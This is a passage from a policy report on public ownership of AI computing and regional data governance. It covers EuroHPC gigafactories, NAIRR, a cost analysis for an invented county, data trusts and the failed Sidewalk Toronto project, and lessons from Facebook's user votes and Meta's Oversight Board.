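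| | Private owner with regulated terms | Public body rents from a hyperscaler | Public body owns the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the managers | Shareholders | Shareholders | Officials, or a board they choose |
| Who may use the machines | Customers who pay the approved price | Anyone the public body picks, for the hours it has bought | Anyone the public body picks |
| Who loses if the chips sit idle | Shareholders, or other customers if the commission agrees | Taxpayers, for hours already bought | Taxpayers |

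Ownership of the chips matters when a provider raises its price, retires the hardware or refuses to serve a customer, as Amazon did with Parler. A public body that rents computing capacity then has only the rights in its contract. A university researcher may not notice who owns the chips in everyday use, because logging in works the same way.

A public body can also own chips and still rely on a hyperscaler for everything around them. *AI Factories* (2025), a paper about Europe's public AI supercomputers, describes two options. The facilities could become full public clouds, or they could supply only the heavy computation while outside clouds provide the part that users log in to. The second option needs fewer staff, but a dispute with the outside cloud provider could lock users out of publicly owned machines.

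### Five public schemes

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that pools money from the EU and participating countries to buy supercomputers, has published the most detailed rules. Its *AI Factories Update* (2026) gives the size of its existing network, and Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the planned size of the next one. The American schemes are the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads, and two state projects, Empire AI in New York and CalCompute in California.

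| Scheme | Size | Who runs it | Who gets time | Suppliers | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Factories | 30,324 AI chips running in January, 27,104 more due | EuroHPC JU's board and 19 host sites | Applicants, after review | Mainly Nvidia and AMD chips | Opening in stages |
| AI gigafactories | Up to seven sites of at least 75,000 or 100,000 chips | Industrial consortia | Public users for a share, paying customers for the rest | To be chosen | Taking bids |
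| NAIRR | A pool of machines and credits | NSF and universities | Researchers who apply | Federal centres and technology companies | Setting up an operations centre |
| Empire AI | Over $400 million pledged at its launch | A consortium of universities and research institutes | Members' researchers | Nvidia chips | First machine running since 2024 |
| CalCompute | Not settled | A 14-member planning group | Not settled | Not settled | Plan due by 1 January 2027 |

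EuroHPC JU owns the AI Factories' new supercomputers outright. According to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), EuroHPC JU can pay up to half the purchase price and half the running costs, and it may hand a supercomputer to its host after five years. EuroHPC JU's board consists of the European Commission, 37 countries and three private members.

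The network's chips, about 57,000 including those on order in January, are fewer than the roughly 100,000 with which xAI opened its Memphis site in 2024. They are also spread across many sites, so no single project can use them all together. JUPITER, in Germany, ranks fifth in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), but entry to that ranking is voluntary, and AI companies leave out many of their largest machines.

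Getting computing time can be slow. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists two application dates a year for large scientific projects, followed by a four-month review. A team that just misses a date could wait ten months for a decision, which is a sixth of a chip's life if the chip lasts five years. AI projects in science wait three months at most, and companies have separate routes, including a "fast lane". The think tank interface studied 13 of the factories and found that universities and research institutes dominate them. It warns that limited industry involvement may put off the start-ups the EU hopes to attract.

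### Europe's gigafactories

The planned gigafactories would be much larger and much less public. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), an industrial consortium builds and operates each site and pays its running costs. The EU may cover up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host country must contribute at least as much as the EU. EuroHPC JU's guidance for bidders also caps the country's share at 17 per cent. If the equipment for 100,000 chips cost €3 billion, the EU and the host country could pay €510 million each and together receive the use of 34,000 chips. The consortium could sell time on the other 66,000.

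Under the regulation, public money can either buy part of the machine or guarantee the purchase of computing time on it. The tender that opened in July 2026 uses the guarantee, according to Open Future, so the public would be a large customer with a contract of at least five years rather than a part-owner. Part of the public's computing time is free for public bodies, EU-funded research and innovation by small firms. EuroHPC JU can also give free time to projects that build advanced models and make them widely available.

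This tenant has unusual rights. The Commission and the countries that pay for a site form a public governance body, which must approve any change in ultimate control, any move of critical assets out of the EU, any significant change of purpose, and access for foreign entities that might threaten EU interests. The body does not have to approve the prices that other customers pay, and the regulation reserves no seat on it for the town where the site stands. When EuroHPC JU's board makes decisions about this body, the Commission has half the votes and 75 per cent are needed to pass, so the Commission can block any of these decisions.

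Much of the money is still uncertain. The headline total is €30 billion, a third of it public, but Open Future puts the firm EU commitment at about €1 billion, enough to pay the EU's full share at only two sites like the one above. Most of the rest depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed. Bidding for the three largest sites closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extends the deadline for the other four to 4 February 2027 so that countries can finish their budgets. EuroHPC JU expects the sites to start operating within 18 months of selection, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

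Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that each gigafactory would be about four times as powerful as the EU's largest data centres today. EuroHPC JU expects each to draw 100 to 250 MW, so all seven would need at most 1,750 MW. American companies are planning much larger sites, and OpenAI's in Savannah would need 3,200 MW by itself.

### American schemes

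The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) depends most on resources that others lend it and can decline to renew. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024 with machines from federal agencies and contributions from companies, including $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft and $30 million of support from Nvidia. In September 2026, NSF announced a permanent operations centre, which the University of California, San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

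A newer NSF programme is closer to what a region might join. It will set up shared computing hubs for researchers, students and teachers through partnerships that include state and local governments. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) gives a budget of $100 million for ten initial hubs, an average of $10 million each. The hypothetical compute utility had assets of $40,000 per chip. At that price, a hub that spent all $10 million on equipment would have 250 chips.

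New York promised up to $275 million of Empire AI's initial $400 million in funding, and universities and private donors pledged the rest. The full amount would buy about 10,000 chips at about $40,000 each. Empire AI serves research at its member institutions, so a county that wanted to test a supplier's software would probably need to partner with a member university.

CalCompute exists mainly as a clause in SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed in 2025. The law calls for a fully owned and hosted cloud platform, preferably within the University of California. It gives labour organisations and public-interest experts seats in the planning group, alongside universities and technologists. The clause takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

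### Testing, refusing and sharing access

The best argument for a local government owning chips is that it can check what it is buying. Suppose a hyperscaler offers a county an AI system for emergency dispatch. If every trial runs on the company's cloud, the company controls which version the county sees and which records are kept. With a few dozen chips of its own, the county could run a freely downloadable model on last year's recorded calls and learn how well it performs. If it performed well enough, the council could refuse the offer with some confidence.

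The county could not run the company's own model on its chips unless the company released it. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues more generally that public computing and open models each fail without the other. Only companies can audit open models if the public has no chips, and whoever runs a public computing scheme becomes another gatekeeper if the only models available are closed.

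Another argument concerns who gets to use AI. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) argues that sustained public investment is essential to reduce dependence on large technology companies, and proposes priority for public-interest uses, published eligibility criteria and independent review. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) compare AI to a public library. They argue that access should not depend on the ability to pay, because AI systems learn from knowledge that the public produced. Unlike a library book, however, an hour of chip time can be used only once. A free service therefore still has to turn people away, and its rules for doing so matter more than a library's.

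### What owning would cost the invented county

Suppose the county buys 1,000 chips for $40 million, borrows the money at 4 per cent and repays it over five years. Power and staff cost $5 million a year whether or not anyone uses the chips. Loan repayments, power and staff together cost an average of $14 million a year, or 7 per cent of the county's present revenue. The county could instead rent chips for $2.77 an hour each, the price the hypothetical utility charged.

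| Share of hours used | Owning, per year | Renting at $2.77 an hour | Renting if the price falls by a quarter each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $14.0 million | $4.9 million | $3.0 million |
| 60% | $14.0 million | $14.6 million | $8.9 million |
| 95% | $14.0 million | $23.1 million | $14.1 million |

If rental prices hold steady, owning chips is cheaper than renting them once they are in use about 58 per cent of the time. If rental prices fall by a quarter each year, owning barely breaks even when the chips are in use almost constantly. The loss of value as hardware ages is therefore the most serious financial objection to buying. A county with 60,000 residents would also struggle to keep 1,000 chips busy, even for a year. On the same assumptions, a 32-chip machine for testing would cost about $450,000 a year. That is poor value per hour, but a small expense for an independent check on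 the contracted systems that run the county's payroll and emergency dispatch.

Politics may also determine where the chips go. The EuroHPC JU expects to put its gigafactories in at least seven countries, whereas a company would probably choose fewer sites, where power is cheap. Spreading them out makes sense if the aim is regional access, but it reduces the computing power available for any one project.

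Public owners buy from the same chipmakers as everyone else. The American company HPE is building the German HammerHAI supercomputer around Nvidia chips, EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in March. For the gigafactories, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American, according to european.cloud (2026). Public ownership therefore gives Europe more control over who uses the chips than over whether it can get them. Lovén adds that projects of this kind have tended to favour national champions in procurement. The gigafactory regulation lets suppliers join the consortia that buy their equipment, subject to stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest.

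### The record of city-owned electricity

American cities have run electric utilities since the 1880s, and publicly owned utilities charge households less on average than private ones. Part of the gap comes from advantages that have little to do with management, such as tax-exempt borrowing and preferential access to cheap federal hydropower. In *The Comparative Advantage of Public Ownership* (2005), the economist John Kwoka tried to control for such differences and found that public utilities had lower costs in distributing power, while private ones had lower costs in generating it.

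Electricity distribution is local, and its equipment lasts for decades. Computing looks more like generation because it ties up large sums in complicated machines, though chips age far faster than power plants. Kwoka's finding therefore gives some support for city ownership of the building and power lines, and less for city ownership of the chips. The electricity record also provides little evidence about political allocation, because a city utility normally connects everyone and so seldom has to choose between applicants.

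Public power in the Pacific Northwest shows the risk of guaranteed purchases. In the 1970s, 88 public and customer-owned utilities there promised to pay for two nuclear plants whether or not the plants ever produced power. Demand grew more slowly than forecast and costs rose sharply. The Washington Public Power Supply System abandoned both plants in 1982. It defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983, after the state's supreme court ruled that the utilities had lacked the authority to make that promise. A council that commits to buying five years of computing takes a similar risk on a smaller scale.

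Public ownership does not guarantee openness. Memphis owns the utility that supplies xAI, and the mayor appoints the utility's board with the council's approval. The council still had no vote on the project before xAI announced it in 2024.

### Rules that users make themselves

A commons is an alternative to both private and government ownership, in which the people who use a resource make and enforce the rules for sharing it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains from adding an animal while everyone bears the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom responded with examples of fisheries, irrigation systems and mountain pastures that their users had managed well for generations under shared rules, which Hardin's pasture lacked. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) identified eight features that lasting schemes tend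 to have, and the gigafactory regulation has some of them.

| Ostrom's feature | In the gigafactory regulation |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | Yes, with defined shares of time |
| Benefits that match contributions and local conditions | Partly: governments' time follows their money, while many users pay nothing |
| Users can change the rules | No, the Commission and member countries vote |
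| Monitors who answer to users | No, the yearly audit goes to EuroHPC JU's board |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | None for users |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | The EU's Court of Justice, for disputes over the hosting agreement |
| Official recognition of users' right to organise | Not addressed |
| Several connected levels of government | Yes: site, country and EU |

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same gap in existing public schemes. NAIRR pools resources and monitors their use, but administrators decide who is eligible and how much each user gets. EuroHPC is the clearest case of connected levels, but it also falls short of self-government by users. Garrido-Merchán attributes part of the difficulty to computing itself, which is easy to measure and withhold, so an owner can exclude people without their cooperation.

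Ostrom's farmers and fishers also stayed for decades and did much of the upkeep. A research team with a free 12-month allocation has less reason to serve on a rules committee. Most of the taxpayers who fund a public machine don't use it, so a board made up only of users might vote itself more machine time at public expense. A workable board for the invented county might give votes to the hospital, college, library and county departments in proportion to the hours each agrees to pay for, and keep some seats for residents who use none. A department that wasted time it had booked could lose priority for a month, then part of its share if it did so again.

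### Questions to settle before buying

A council considering its own capacity should get written answers to these questions before it signs a purchase order or a long rental contract.

1. What will the machine do that rented time cannot? If the answer is independent testing, a few dozen chips may be enough.
2. Who has committed to use it in the third year, and for how many hours? Expressions of interest do not pay for idle chips.
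3. Who pays for its replacement? In the 1,000-chip example, the county would need to set aside $8 million a year on top of its loan repayments to buy another $40 million machine after five years without borrowing.
4. Which parts will still come from a hyperscaler? The login system, storage and software can each recreate the dependence that the purchase was meant to reduce.
5. Who allocates time, by what published rules, and who hears the appeal of an applicant they turn down?
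6. Who will judge the project's power, water and noise? If the council owns the machine, it should not be the only body that rules on its own planning application.

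## Placing regional data in a trust

A county that owns its computers may still have little say over what companies do with data about its residents. Traffic cameras, hospitals and water meters produce records that could train AI systems, and the terms for reusing them are usually set in contracts that few people read. A data trust gives control of such data to trustees, who must act for named beneficiaries. The trustees, who are independent of the company and the council, can refuse a use and can be made to defend that decision in court. The best-known attempt to create a data trust for a city, in Toronto, was abandoned before it had governed any data.

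### What a legal trust does

In an ordinary trust, a settlor hands over property and writes the terms, and a trustee manages it for the beneficiaries. If a woman puts a house in trust for her grandchildren, a trustee who rents it cheaply to a friend breaches the duty of loyalty, even if the friend looks after the house perfectly. Element AI and Nesta's *Data Trusts*, a 2019 white paper by an AI company and an innovation foundation, adds duties of prudence and diligence. If a beneficiary alleges harm, the trustee must show that he or she acted in the beneficiaries' interest. A resident who sues a technology company usually has to prove the harm, and the evidence is in the company's own files.

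Data doesn't fit well in a trust. Trust law developed around property, and courts often don't treat data as property. A hospital that puts a copy of its records in trust still has the originals, whereas someone who puts a house in trust no longer controls it. One record can also concern several people. A genetic test reveals something about the patient's sister, so it is unclear whether the patient alone should be able to put the result in a trust or take it out.

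A broad group of beneficiaries also makes trustees' decisions harder to justify, as Sean McDonald, who writes on data governance, explains in a 2019 essay for the Global Solutions Initiative. A commuter who wants faster roads and a resident who doesn't want a camera outside her house could both be beneficiaries of a county traffic trust. A trustee can be loyal to both and still not know whether to approve the camera, so the trust's terms have to state which purposes come first.

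Lawyers can avoid some of this by putting rights over the data in trust and leaving the data where it is. A county may have a contractual right to inspect a supplier's records, have them deleted or forbid their reuse. The law does treat such a right as property, and the county can usually assign it to trustees if the contract allows. Houser and Bagby (2023), writing about the United States, similarly describe a data trust as a set of contracts that places an independent fiduciary, a person legally bound to act for others, between large technology companies and the people whose data they use.

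### Trusts, cooperatives and intermediaries

The strictest version is the "bottom-up" data trust, which the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019. People would pool their data, or their legal rights over it, and would usually be both settlors and beneficiaries. They could choose between trusts with different terms, such as one generous to medical research and another closed to all commercial use. Professional trustees would then bargain for them, partly because this would save people time. Element AI and Nesta cite an estimate that reading the privacy policy of every website a person visits would take 244 hours a year.

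According to Element AI and Nesta's summary, the proposal needs trusts that are easy to create and keep data secure, and trustees who can compel a company to erase data or transfer it elsewhere. European law gives individuals similar rights to erasure and transfer. The United States has no general federal data protection law, so an American trustee would have to rely on state law or contracts.

The bargaining power is also less certain than the proposal suggests. If 6,000 of the invented county's 60,000 residents withheld their location data from a map company, it would lose a tenth of its local data but could still detect every traffic jam from the other drivers' data. A few hundred patients with a rare disease might be nearly the only source of data on it, so they could set terms that the drivers could not.

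Many arrangements called data trusts have no trustees in this sense. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, uses the name for any legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data.

| | Who decides about the data | Duty to the people it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary data trust | Trustees | Loyalty, which a court can enforce |
| Looser "data trust" | A board, under a contract or charter | Whatever the documents say |
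| Data cooperative | Members, usually by vote | Mainly the cooperative's own rules |
| EU data intermediary | The people or companies sharing data | Neutrality, plus acting in individuals' best interests when helping them use their rights |

Garrido-Merchán describes data cooperatives as modelled on credit unions, with members owning the curation and analysis of data. Cooperatives are more democratic than trusts, but majority votes can disadvantage a minority. Members of a health cooperative might vote to license everyone's records, including those of the few patients whose rare conditions make them easy to recognise. A trustee would have to consider those patients' interests too, but could also refuse a use that most members wanted.

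The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates companies that connect people who hold data with people who want it. These intermediaries must notify a national authority, keep the service in a separate legal entity and not exploit the data for their own purposes. These rules are closer to those for a neutral broker than to trust law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal the act and move a lighter version into the Data Act, with voluntary registration. If that happens, a region that wants the stricter safeguards would have to write them into its own contracts.

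### Sidewalk Toronto

In March 2017 Waterfront Toronto invited bids to develop Quayside, 12 acres of port land. The federal, Ontario and city governments had created this non-profit corporation but did not run it day to day. It chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, which proposed a neighbourhood with sensors throughout. *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons?* (2023), which draws on 17 interviews with people on both sides of the controversy over this choice, reports that several Waterfront Toronto employees had helped Sidewalk Labs prepare its bid. The board then had three days to review the agreement, at the request of the prime minister's office.

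Sidewalk Labs' bid contained little about data beyond a promise to protect privacy. After months of criticism, the company proposed a "civic data trust" in October 2018. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who was advising the company, resigned that month. Sidewalk Labs had committed to removing identifying details from its own data at the point of collection, but would not guarantee that other companies on the site would do the same.

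The full plan, about 1,500 pages long, came out in June 2019. It covered 190 acres, nearly 16 times the area that Waterfront Toronto had offered, and replaced the civic trust with an "Urban Data Trust". *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing* (Scassa, 2020) gives the most detailed account of how the trust would have worked. The trust would have governed "urban data", meaning information, personal or not, that anyone gathered in the area's physical environment, including streets, parks, shops and some private buildings.

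Anyone who wanted to collect or use such data would have had to apply to the trust, show a beneficial purpose, remove identifying details by default, and obtain explicit consent before selling the data or using it for advertising. A public register would have shown the location of every sensor. The trust could have charged fees, audited collectors and removed the sensors of those who broke the rules. Its five members would have been a data governance expert and one person each from universities, the public sector, business and the community. Dan Doctoroff, who ran Sidewalk Labs, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that his company would be "in the same position as everyone else" when it applied (openparliament.ca).

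Because the definition depended on location, it covered some odd cases. Scassa points out that volunteers counting park visitors with an app would have needed permission, as would an environmentalist measuring air quality or a garage owner installing security cameras. If Toronto's elected council had decided to put sensors on lamp posts across the city, the trust could have refused to allow them in this district.

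Sidewalk Labs also excluded "transaction data" from the definition, meaning data that people provide through apps, websites and service accounts. A ride-hailing company would have needed approval for the cameras on its cars but not for its records of who travelled where and what they paid. McDonald objected that the more sensitive the data, the more the company would own it.

### Rejection and withdrawal

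Critics objected most to who had designed the trust. The Centre for Free Expression (2019), at a Toronto university, called it highly problematic for a vendor to propose the rules that would govern its own business. In September 2019 Ontario's privacy commissioner, Brian Beamish, wrote to Waterfront Toronto that Canadian law had no category of "urban data", that a private scheme could not override the law on personal data, and that the trust might approve a project that the commissioner later found illegal.

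Waterfront Toronto's board let the project continue that October, but only after Sidewalk Labs agreed to drop the trust and the category of urban data, return to the original 12 acres, and follow existing privacy law. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association had already sued, arguing that Waterfront Toronto had no authority to make data policy or to hand that job to a company. No court decided the question, because Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project on 7 May 2020 and the association dropped the case.

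Sidewalk Labs blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic for the project's end. National Magazine's *Designing data trusts*, from the Canadian Bar Association, says that even supporters acknowledged that the real reason had more to do with the company's plans for personal data. But Sidewalk Labs had given up the trust six months earlier, which complicates this explanation. It had also lost most of the land it wanted in order to make the project viable, according to Communitech's *The Ambitious Venture of Sidewalk Labs*. The dispute over data was probably one cause of the project's end, but not the only one. The project also had public support, with 55 per cent of Torontonians in favour and 17 per cent opposed in a poll earlier in 2019.

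### Whether the model or the law was at fault

Austin and Lie (2021), in *Data Trusts and the Governance of Smart Environments*, argue that the Urban Data Trust was an incoherent model because it was unclear what problem it was supposed to solve, who would oversee it, and how it related to existing privacy law.

Scassa's history supports the first criticism and helps explain it. Local technology firms feared that Sidewalk Labs would keep the data to itself, so the company promised open access. Residents feared surveillance, so it promised to review what people collected and why. These promises conflict because anyone can download open data, including people whose applications the trust would have refused. Austin and Lie note that the reasons for reviewing collection, such as harm to whole communities, apply equally to disclosure. A trust could have resolved the conflict by publishing some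 data and restricting the rest, but it would have had to say which goal came first.

The trust would have had strong powers on paper, but as a private non-profit with no statute behind it, it could probably have enforced its rules only through contracts and the courts. The community would have had one vote in five. Botero Arcila, in *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable* (2025), finds a deeper problem in Waterfront Toronto, which freedom of information laws did not cover and whose board worked at a distance from elected officials. The city would eventually have had to approve the plans, but the mayor could support the project without taking responsibility for it. Adding community members to the trust would not have made Waterfront Toronto or the mayor more accountable.

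The explanations differ on how the trust related to privacy law. Austin and Lie argue that setting it up as a private corporation would have put it entirely outside public privacy regulation. On Scassa's reading of the plan, collectors would still have had to obey both privacy law and the trust's rules, so the gap concerned the trust's own conduct. Botero Arcila considers the law more at fault. Canadian rules required companies to get consent, which nobody can meaningfully give to a sensor in a street, and required a city to have legal authority to collect personal data. Botero Arcila argues that Sidewalk Labs had broadly followed current academic thinking, but that no legal framework existed to make the result trustworthy.

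New legislation could have fixed much of this. Ontario has since changed its law so that bodies outside government can manage data from several sources. But even if a statute had given the Urban Data Trust inspectors and the power to issue fines, the trust would still have been responsible for both opening data and guarding it, so Austin and Lie's first criticism holds even if Botero Arcila's account is right. Scassa would instead have started by having the organisations that held data and the people with a stake in it decide together what to share and why.

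### What the pilots left behind

In 2019 the Open Data Institute, working with the British government, completed three trials of data trusts. One covered the illegal wildlife trade, another covered food waste, and the third covered data on parking spaces and council-housing heating in the London borough of Greenwich. The trials produced designs, and some organisations were interested in sharing data, but no working data trust resulted. Lawyers who advised the institute concluded that trust law was unsuitable, partly because data isn't property in English law, and suggested contracts and company structures instead.

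The Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme involving Delacroix and Lawrence, later supported three pilots closer to their idea. They were for residents of Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, general practice patients, and families in a Scottish birth study. The pilots mainly explored what a trust might look like and whether people wanted one, so they give little evidence about how trustees behave when a company offers a lot of money for something the members would dislike.

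*Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, identifies the trustee's role as the clearest gap between theory and practice. The gap is serious because the trustee is what distinguishes a trust from a data-sharing contract. *Spotlight on data trusts* (2024), from the Digital Impact Alliance, a development organisation, adds that data owners often want a return before they will share anything.

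Institutions with a narrower purpose have done better. UK Biobank, a charity rather than a legal trust, holds health data from about 500,000 people and gives approved researchers access to it. It has a clear purpose, steady funders and participants who agreed to join. Ontario opened a health data platform for COVID-19 research in July 2020, two months after Sidewalk Labs withdrew. *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons?* calls it the province's first data trust. The platform granted access only for research, whereas Sidewalk Labs' plan would have allowed commercial reuse. The province kept its rights to the data and to the intellectual property that the project produced.

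Most recent projects that supply data for AI training have not used trustees. In June 2025 Harvard's library released nearly a million public domain books for this purpose. The Mozilla Data Collective, which started the same year, lets communities share datasets under licence terms they choose, so a group that has recorded its own language can decide who may train on the recordings.

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, introduced a technical approach in July 2025 with a model called FlexOlmo. Each data owner trains a separate part of the model on its own machines and contributes that part without handing over the data. The owner can later withdraw the part, and the rest of the model still works. This makes it much more practical for an organisation to refuse the use of its data, but not for one patient among thousands whose records trained the same part.

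### A design for the invented county

The invented county has cameras at 120 road junctions, and its hospital holds the records of 40,000 patients. The hyperscaler that wants to build the campus would like to train AI on the camera data and the patient records. A single trust for all "county data" would repeat Toronto's mistake, because the two datasets concern different people and carry different risks. The county could set up two trusts that share an office.

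| | Traffic trust | Health trust |
|---|---|---|
| What the trustees control | The county's contract rights over the camera data | Approval of any research use of the hospital's records |
| Beneficiaries | Everyone who uses the roads | The hospital's patients |
| Permitted purposes | Road safety, signal timing, planning for construction traffic | Research to improve care, including training diagnostic models |
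| Forbidden purposes | Advertising, resale, tracking named drivers | Insurance, marketing, decisions about jobs |
| Individual refusal | Impractical, so cameras delete video after 24 hours | Any patient may opt out |
| Who can go to court | The state attorney general | Patients |

The last row follows from American trust law. A private trust needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify, such as patients. Road users are too broad a group for a private trust, but a charitable trust can serve the public at large. The state attorney general normally enforces charitable trusts.

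The traffic trust could publish vehicle counts for anyone to use, but small counts can reveal somebody's routine even without a name or number plate, such as a count of one car leaving a road with four houses at 5.10 every weekday morning. The trustees could publish only totals of at least ten vehicles, combining quieter periods until they reach that number. Any company could then use the published counts to train AI, and the trustees could not stop it, so they would have to be content with every possible use before releasing them.

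Each trust would have seven trustees. Three would be ordinary beneficiaries, who would be residents drawn by lot from volunteers for the traffic trust and patients elected by other patients for the health trust. A state judge would appoint two experts, in privacy law and data security, and the council and the hospital would each nominate one trustee. Nobody who worked for an applicant or for the county's cloud provider could serve. Commercial AI training would need five votes, so the three beneficiaries could block it together. Beamish thought the Toronto trust should have chosen members for their expertise rather than the sector they came from, and this design only partly does that.

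Suppose the hyperscaler asks to train a model on emergency admissions, to predict which patients will need intensive care. The hospital's lawyers would first check that the law allows it. Under the federal health privacy rule, research on identifiable records generally needs the patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board. The trustees would then decide whether the project served patients. They could refuse a lawful project but could not approve an unlawful one. This settles how the trust relates to privacy law, which Toronto's plan left unclear. If the trustees approved, the training would take place on machines the hospital controls, and the company could take away the model but not the records.

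Removing a patient's data after a model has been trained on it is harder. If 400 of the 40,000 patients opted out six months into the licence, the hospital could exclude their records from new work within a day, but the finished model would already have learned from them. The trustees could let the licence expire after 18 months and renew it only if the company had retrained the model without those records. The 400 patients would then wait a year for their opt-out to take full effect, and someone who opted out just after the licence began would wait almost 18 months. A shorter licence would protect patients better but deter more researchers.

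The shared office might cost $700,000 a year, or about $12 a resident, for three staff, secure computing, legal advice and insurance. If it were funded entirely by fees of $10,000 per approved project, it would need 70 approvals a year, which would give the trustees a strong incentive to approve applications. Charging for every application, approved or not, would remove that incentive, but the trustees would still need to attract applicants. The council could instead pay $500,000 a year under a five-year commitment, with the other $200,000 coming from 20 application fees.

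The campus's development contract might be a better source of funding. An endowment of $17.5 million, earning 4 per cent, would cover the whole cost as long as costs didn't rise. The endowment is less than 0.1 per cent of the company's $20 billion budget. The company would have to pay it all before construction, because a yearly grant would let it stop paying after a decision it disliked.

The trustees also need protection from the council. They could serve staggered four-year terms, and only a court could remove one early, for a breach of duty or a conflict of interest. Otherwise a council keen to please the company could dismiss trustees for rejecting its application. The trust's terms should also require the trust to answer public records requests as a county department would, since moving records to a separate body could otherwise keep residents from getting them, as Waterfront Toronto's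 status did.

### What the trustees could not control

The trustees would receive only the rights that the county or the hospital already held. If the county's old contract lets the camera supplier reuse footage to improve its products, putting the contract in trust doesn't cancel that permission. The trustees could press for a change when the contract comes up for renewal. Goldsmith, a Harvard professor of urban policy, argues that local governments must negotiate data terms on residents' behalf because so few people read them. The invented county would negotiate with its cloud provider from a weak position, because it could not leave the provider quickly or cheaply.

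The trust would have no power over data that companies collect for themselves. The county's cameras cover 120 junctions, while a phone maps service can follow traffic on almost every road. If the trustees refused to share the camera data with the company behind such a service, its maps might be slightly worse, but the company would still know far more about residents' journeys than the trustees do. To limit what the company collects, residents would need privacy laws that apply to it directly.

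Controlling the data would not give the trustees control of the computers that process it. If the hospital moved its research system to the hyperscaler's cloud, the trustees could insist on holding the encryption keys and on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a machine works on it. These measures would make it much harder for the provider to read the records, but the hospital would still depend on the provider's prices and hardware. The campus would also keep using power and water whatever the trustees decided, because its computers could process data from anywhere in the world.

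## Keeping the governing body accountable with the evidence from online platforms

A utility commission, a public owner or a board of trustees can check a company, but each can also fail the people it serves. A commission may rely on the company's figures, and trustees may stop refusing anything. The best-documented attempts to make private rule-makers accountable involve online platforms. Companies such as Facebook write and enforce rules for hundreds of millions of people. Since 2009, they or their regulators have tried user votes, a court-like body, published reports, paid audits, data access for researchers, appeals and fines.

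### Facebook's votes

In early 2009 users protested against new terms that seemed to let Facebook keep their content indefinitely, and the company promised to hold a vote on any proposed change that drew 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company if 30 per cent of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, a study of the scheme, found that only two of eleven proposals over three years drew enough comments. Facebook also put the scheme's founding documents to a vote, without requiring 7,000 comments first.

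| Vote | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 0.32% of about 200 million users | About 75% for the new terms | Waived the 30% threshold and adopted them |
| June 2012 | Under 0.04% of over 900 million | Large majority for the old terms | Treated the result as advice and adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | Under 0.07% of over a billion | 88% for the old terms | Treated the result as advice and adopted the new ones |

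Facebook waived its turnout threshold the only time that voters agreed with the company, as the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported. Facebook also said it would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but it was still 30 per cent in 2012. The last vote, held that year, was partly about whether users should keep voting. Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) announced for the company that 589,141 of 668,872 voters, almost nine in ten, wanted to keep the existing policies, and that Facebook would adopt the new ones, which ended user voting, the same day.

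Facebook could reasonably argue that a few hundred thousand people, probably the angriest, should not necessarily bind a billion. But the threshold was about 300 million voters in one week, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center criticised at the time, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*. Because a failed vote left Facebook free to act, every user who ignored the ballot in effect helped the company.

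A county could reproduce this by accident. Suppose the invented county has 42,000 registered voters and its council wants to sell the public computers it bought. A 30 per cent turnout threshold would require 12,600 votes. A special election with 15 per cent turnout would produce only 6,300, so the sale would go ahead even if everyone voted against it. The county could prevent this by holding the vote alongside a general election, when perhaps 23,000 people turn out anyway, and by keeping the existing arrangement if turnout falls below the threshold. The council also should not be able to abolish the vote by itself.

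### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, is the closest thing to a court that a technology company has built. Meta, then called Facebook, created it to review decisions about what people may post. Users who lose an appeal within Meta can apply to the Board, which chooses a few cases. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Its wider recommendations about Meta's rules are not binding, but Meta has to respond publicly.

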